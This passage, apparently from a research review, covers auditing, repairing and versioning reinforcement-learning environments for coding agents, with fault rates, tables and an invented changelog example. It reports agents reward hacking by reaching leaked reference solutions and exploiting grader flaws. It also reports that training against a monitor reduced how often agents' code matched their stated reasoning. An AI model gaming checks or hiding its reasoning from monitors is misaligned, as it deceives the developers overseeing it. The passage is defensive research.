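- *Warning signs.* The developers searched the agent's commands and the environment's replies for patterns suggesting that the agent had reached an answer or the grader.
- *Suspicious scores.* When many sessions end on exactly the same score, one fixed response is often earning credit on every task. The developers also reconstructed the work behind the three best sessions in each environment to see what it did.

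They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

The fixes covered 114 code repositories. The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was that some form of the reference answer reached the agent, usually through feedback or error messages. Technical failures ended sessions in 49 environments, and 34 graded work wrongly or contained broken tasks. Some environments had several faults. Faults unrelated to cheating also matter, because an agent that gets a zero when the grader breaks will learn as if its work had been bad.

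Many kinds of fault were first found in the agent's sessions, and fixing one often moved the problem elsewhere. In one set of programming tasks, the developers cut off a source of published solutions, but a later audit found that 24 of 66 sessions had obtained solutions by another route. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. On the day of the first fix, a developer could have correctly recorded that the leak was closed but wrongly expected the problem to be solved. Safeguards also blocked honest work or hid results in 23 environments, which then needed fixes.

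Zarov and colleagues group these faults by mechanism, so a reader can't tell which were still unfixed at step 50 or which saved versions of the model had trained on them.

They don't describe their collection, most of it built in-house, as model-generated, so the case applies to generated environments mostly by analogy. Some of the environments they took from public releases are exceptions. Li and colleagues include one of them, Endless Terminals, in their survey of synthesized environments, and Xiaomi used agents to write many of the tasks and tests for *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Xiaomi's developers had a "hack agent" search their environments for shortcuts and made repairs until it found none. Even so, Zarov and colleagues found that an agent could access the reference solution in 519 of the 2,698 coding tasks they took from Xiaomi. The public copies may differ from those Xiaomi tested, but anyone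 who downloaded them needed to audit them again.

### Repairs before and during training

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the timing of a repair matters. They trained a small model on 256 programming tasks with eight known types of weakness, and gave each task a version number. When a program detected a possible shortcut, a larger model proposed a repair. The new version took effect only if the task's wording was unchanged, the shortcut no longer earned credit and known good solutions still passed. The attempt that had exposed the weakness kept its reward, so the agent gained nothing by disguising what it was doing.

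| Repairs | Shortcuts during training | Test tasks solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Before training, task by task | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Before training, copied to similar tasks | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| During training, copied to similar tasks | 0.06% | 46.7% |
| The same, delayed by 20 steps | 0.21% | 45.0% |
| The same, delayed by 50 steps | 0.38% | 39.2% |

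The gap between copied repairs made before training and those made during it is only six of 120 test tasks, so it is uncertain. A gap is plausible, though, because before training the repairing model missed two of the eight types of weakness, which surfaced only as the agent improved.

An agent can also keep taking shortcuts it learned in a faulty environment after the environment is repaired. In one run, Lu and colleagues started making repairs after 80 steps, when shortcuts were already common. Within two steps, shortcuts on the training tasks fell from 88.3% of attempts to none, but the agent still took them in 85.7% of attempts on unrepaired test tasks. A changelog should therefore list the saved models that trained on the faulty version, because they may still have the problem after the environment is fixed.

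### Fault rates in public and generated environments

Developers need some idea of how many faults to expect. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, told to look for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks, found them in 409. Of those, 238 came from *SETA* (2026), a collection written by models. In *SETA*'s own check, a judge model had looked for design flaws that made tasks unsolvable and found them in about 2%. *SETA* also warns that one agent writes both the solution and the tests, so the two can share a hidden assumption that running them together won't reveal.

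Rajan later extended his audit, covered above, to more collections, including *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired set of programming tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Collection | What the auditors found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Five sets of terminal tasks | shortcuts in 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) | *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* |
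| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28 of 89 tasks needed repair (31%) | Buchanan and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, after repair | shortcuts in 23 of 100 sampled tasks | Rajan |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | shortcuts in 9 of 112 tasks (8%) | Rajan |
| R2E-Gym training data | 26 of 485 rewarded solutions were wrong (5.4%) | Rajan |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data | 9 of 384 rewarded solutions were wrong (2.3%) | Rajan |

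These rates measure different things. A task may permit a shortcut that no agent takes, so the share of tasks with shortcuts can be much higher than the share of rewarded solutions that are wrong. Developers may also report other measures, such as how many environments build. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that over 90% of the model-written environments for that system built correctly, but this figure doesn't show how many scored solutions correctly.

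Repairs also don't bring the rate to zero. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults and kept 642 of the original 731 tasks, and Rajan made his finding after that review. *K2-Horizon* (2026) ran its model on the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, 2.1. A judge model rated 24 of the 500 successes as unearned, all on 10 of the 89 tasks. A changelog entry that calls an environment "repaired" should therefore also name the model used to try to break it afterward.

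### Environments with version numbers

To trace a fault to a fix, an investigator must know exactly which environment was running. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model whose environments are separate installable packages. Each package contains tasks, a procedure for running an attempt, and scoring functions, and developers can set the exact versions of the other software it uses. Many training systems instead keep environments in folders inside the training code, which makes environment versions harder to track or compare.

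A version history leaves out the reasons for a change. For example, INTELLECT-3's mathematics environment sends every answer that its rule-based verifier rejects to a judge model for a second check. This step is visible in the code, but the reason for it is in the developers' report, where they explain that the rules had been rejecting a significant number of correct answers.

Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* also treats environments as packages. But its sample installation commands don't specify a version, so the same command may install different code later. Many of the environments run on a remote server that its owner can update, so developers would have to record the server's version too.

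A good version record includes evidence that the change worked. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) describes gpu-train-debug, an environment of 1,877 tasks about diagnosing failed training jobs. In an early version, information attached to the tasks revealed the answers, and a simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000. After Sagtani and Garg fixed this, the same rule scored 0.296, while a mid-range language model scored 0.676, inside the target band of 0.60 to 0.75. Anyone can rerun both tests on the public release, version 0.4.1.

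Environments can also change when nobody edits them. Twelve of the 28 faulty Terminal-Bench tasks relied on software packages or websites that had changed since the tasks were released. Buchanan and colleagues want every release to have a version number, a fingerprint for each task and a public record of what changed. Their repairs changed some agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points.

Versions that weren't recorded are hard to recover later. *BAPR* (2026), a study of robot-style control, didn't archive its software versions. It later found different versions of the simulator on its machines and couldn't rule out an effect on its main comparison. Rajan had a related problem with a repair program that looked up known shortcuts by their position in a file. A later run had overwritten the file, so the program worked on the wrong version of 19 out of 20 shortcuts without producing an error.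 A fingerprint of each shortcut would have exposed the mismatch.

### What software can log, and what it can't

Software can keep most of this record automatically. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists what a reproducible experiment should save, including the versions of the code, environment and simulator, the settings, the random seeds and the raw logs. The system described in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) writes such a record at every stage, stores it with the files it describes and puts a copy in a central registry. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), nobody can reconstruct a model's training history afterward, because repeating the training may give a different result.

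For a run like Avalon-M1's, the log should also include every difference between versions, each environment's share of training and the distribution of its scores. The share matters because a fix can change it. Avalon-M1's training program chose environments more often when their scores were changing. If an environment's scores had been flat, a sharp drop after a fix could make the program about 1.5 times as likely to choose that environment under the published settings.

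In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues also wanted a record of why people made a change, what they expected it to do, and whether they were right. Much of this never appears in the code. For example, Zarov and colleagues describe four designs for protecting their graders that they considered and rejected. Comparing versions of the code wouldn't reveal these designs because nobody built them.

Some researchers already write down their expectations in advance. After a pilot, Sagtani and Garg changed their main question and fixed in writing how they would describe each possible result. They tested whether reinforcement learning would add anything after the model had learned from worked examples. On familiar kinds of task it added 0.22 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51, which counted as "no detectable gain" under their rule. Lu and colleagues predicted that repairs during training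 would at least halve the rate of shortcuts, and reported that the repairs did so.

Both teams did this once per study. Nobody could do it properly for every small fix, but many fixes share a cause. In Lu and colleagues' most successful run, 11 of the 352 repairs were original and the other 341 were copies applied to similar tasks. Software could log every repair, and people would only have to explain the 11 original ones.

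### Letting a model write the explanation

A model can draft a fluent reason for any change, but the evidence gives developers little reason to believe it. In one of Rajan's experiments, a judge model rated 7 of 8 faulty tasks as repaired, but only one repair worked when he ran the new tests against the known shortcuts. In another, 65 of 105 usable model-written tests rejected the correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues' auditing agents did better, but only 57.1% of the tasks they flagged were among those repaired in the final release, and they missed 28.6% of the repaired tasks. The agents may propose changes, and people decide whether to accept them.

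Training can also make models' accounts less reliable. Lu and colleagues penalized an agent solving programming tasks for output that looked suspicious to a monitoring model. The share of its successful attempts in which the code matched the stated reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. This doesn't show that a model would misreport changes in a log, but it is a reason not to reward a model for writing entries that reviewers like.

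People's notes can also be wrong. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of robot software, describes experiments in which the recorded seeds were supposed to control the environment's randomness, but the code never passed them on. Its rule is to treat any description as a hypothesis until someone has checked it by running the code.

Much of the explanation for a change can be written in a form that software can test. Before the change takes effect, a language model could draft the reason, link it to the sessions that prompted it and predict the new scores. An engineer would correct and sign the draft, and a program would later compare the prediction with the results. Sagtani and Garg similarly used a language model to help run their study and draft their paper, then checked the paper's numbers against saved results. These checks can't show whether the stated reason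 was the real one. A model that sees only the code might attribute a change to fairness when the developers made it to save money.

### Triggers for a training run

Software can check the form's update triggers at every audit if they are written as numerical thresholds. The thresholds below are suggestions, except for the band in the fourth row.

| What software watches in each environment | Threshold | Why |
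|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shortcuts, averaged over ten steps | 5% of attempts | Lu and colleagues date the onset of hacking from 20%, which is late for an alarm |
| Sessions ending on the same partial score | 10% | the figure was 24% in one faulty Avalon-M1 environment |
| Score of a trivial program | above 0.30 | gpu-train-debug's keyword rule scored 0.296 after repair |
| Score of a fixed reference model | outside 0.60 to 0.75 | target band for gpu-train-debug |
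| Known correct solution | any failure | software or websites may have changed |
| Generator, verifier, judge model or simulator | any new version | each can change the reward |

Lu and colleagues' definition of onset also requires the rate to stay at 10% or more for another 20 steps. That makes sense for describing a run afterward, but it is too slow for an alarm. They also had a separate, trusted grader to count shortcuts. Other developers would have to estimate the rate by checking a sample of sessions.

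False alarms are unavoidable. If each of the first four triggers had a 1% chance of going off by mistake, 147 environments would produce about six false alarms per audit. Software could respond to each alarm by opening a changelog entry and pausing the environment until someone has looked at it, but it shouldn't remove flagged tasks permanently. When Lu and colleagues tried that, only 5 of 256 tasks were left by step 55, and shortcuts became more common than with no intervention.

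The entry below is an illustration. The environment, in which an agent handles airline refunds, and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Version 1.4 to 1.5, from step 118; one scoring rule changed, affecting 900 tasks | software |
| Trigger | 130 of 420 sessions (31%) ended on exactly 0.40 | software |
| Checks | All 900 reference solutions still pass; the 130 sessions now score 0 | software |
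| Exposure | 2.1% of training since step 61; saved models from steps 80 and 100 affected | software |
| Reason | The verifier gave 0.40 for making no wrong changes to bookings, so doing nothing earned 0.40 on every task. It now gives this credit only if the agent also completes the refund | engineer, from a model's draft |
| Rejected alternative | Removing the credit altogether, because agents would then lose nothing by making changes that nobody requested | engineer |
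| Expected | Average score falls from 0.58 to about 0.46, then recovers to 0.55 by step 138; no fall on the fixed test set | engineer, before step 118 |
| Result, added at step 138 | Average fell to 0.47 and recovered to 0.56; test set unchanged; sessions with unrequested changes rose from 3% to 8%, which nobody had expected; new entry opened | software and engineer |

The engineer could calculate the first expected figure by rescoring the old sessions:

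$$0.58 - 0.31 \times 0.40 \approx 0.46$$

After the fix, an agent that fails to complete the refund loses nothing by making other changes, which is the problem the engineer had hoped to avoid by keeping the credit. An engineer who looked only at the scores would have considered the fix a success, because they changed as predicted. The entry includes the rejected alternative and the reason for rejecting it, so whoever reviews the fix at step 138 knows to count the unrequested changes.
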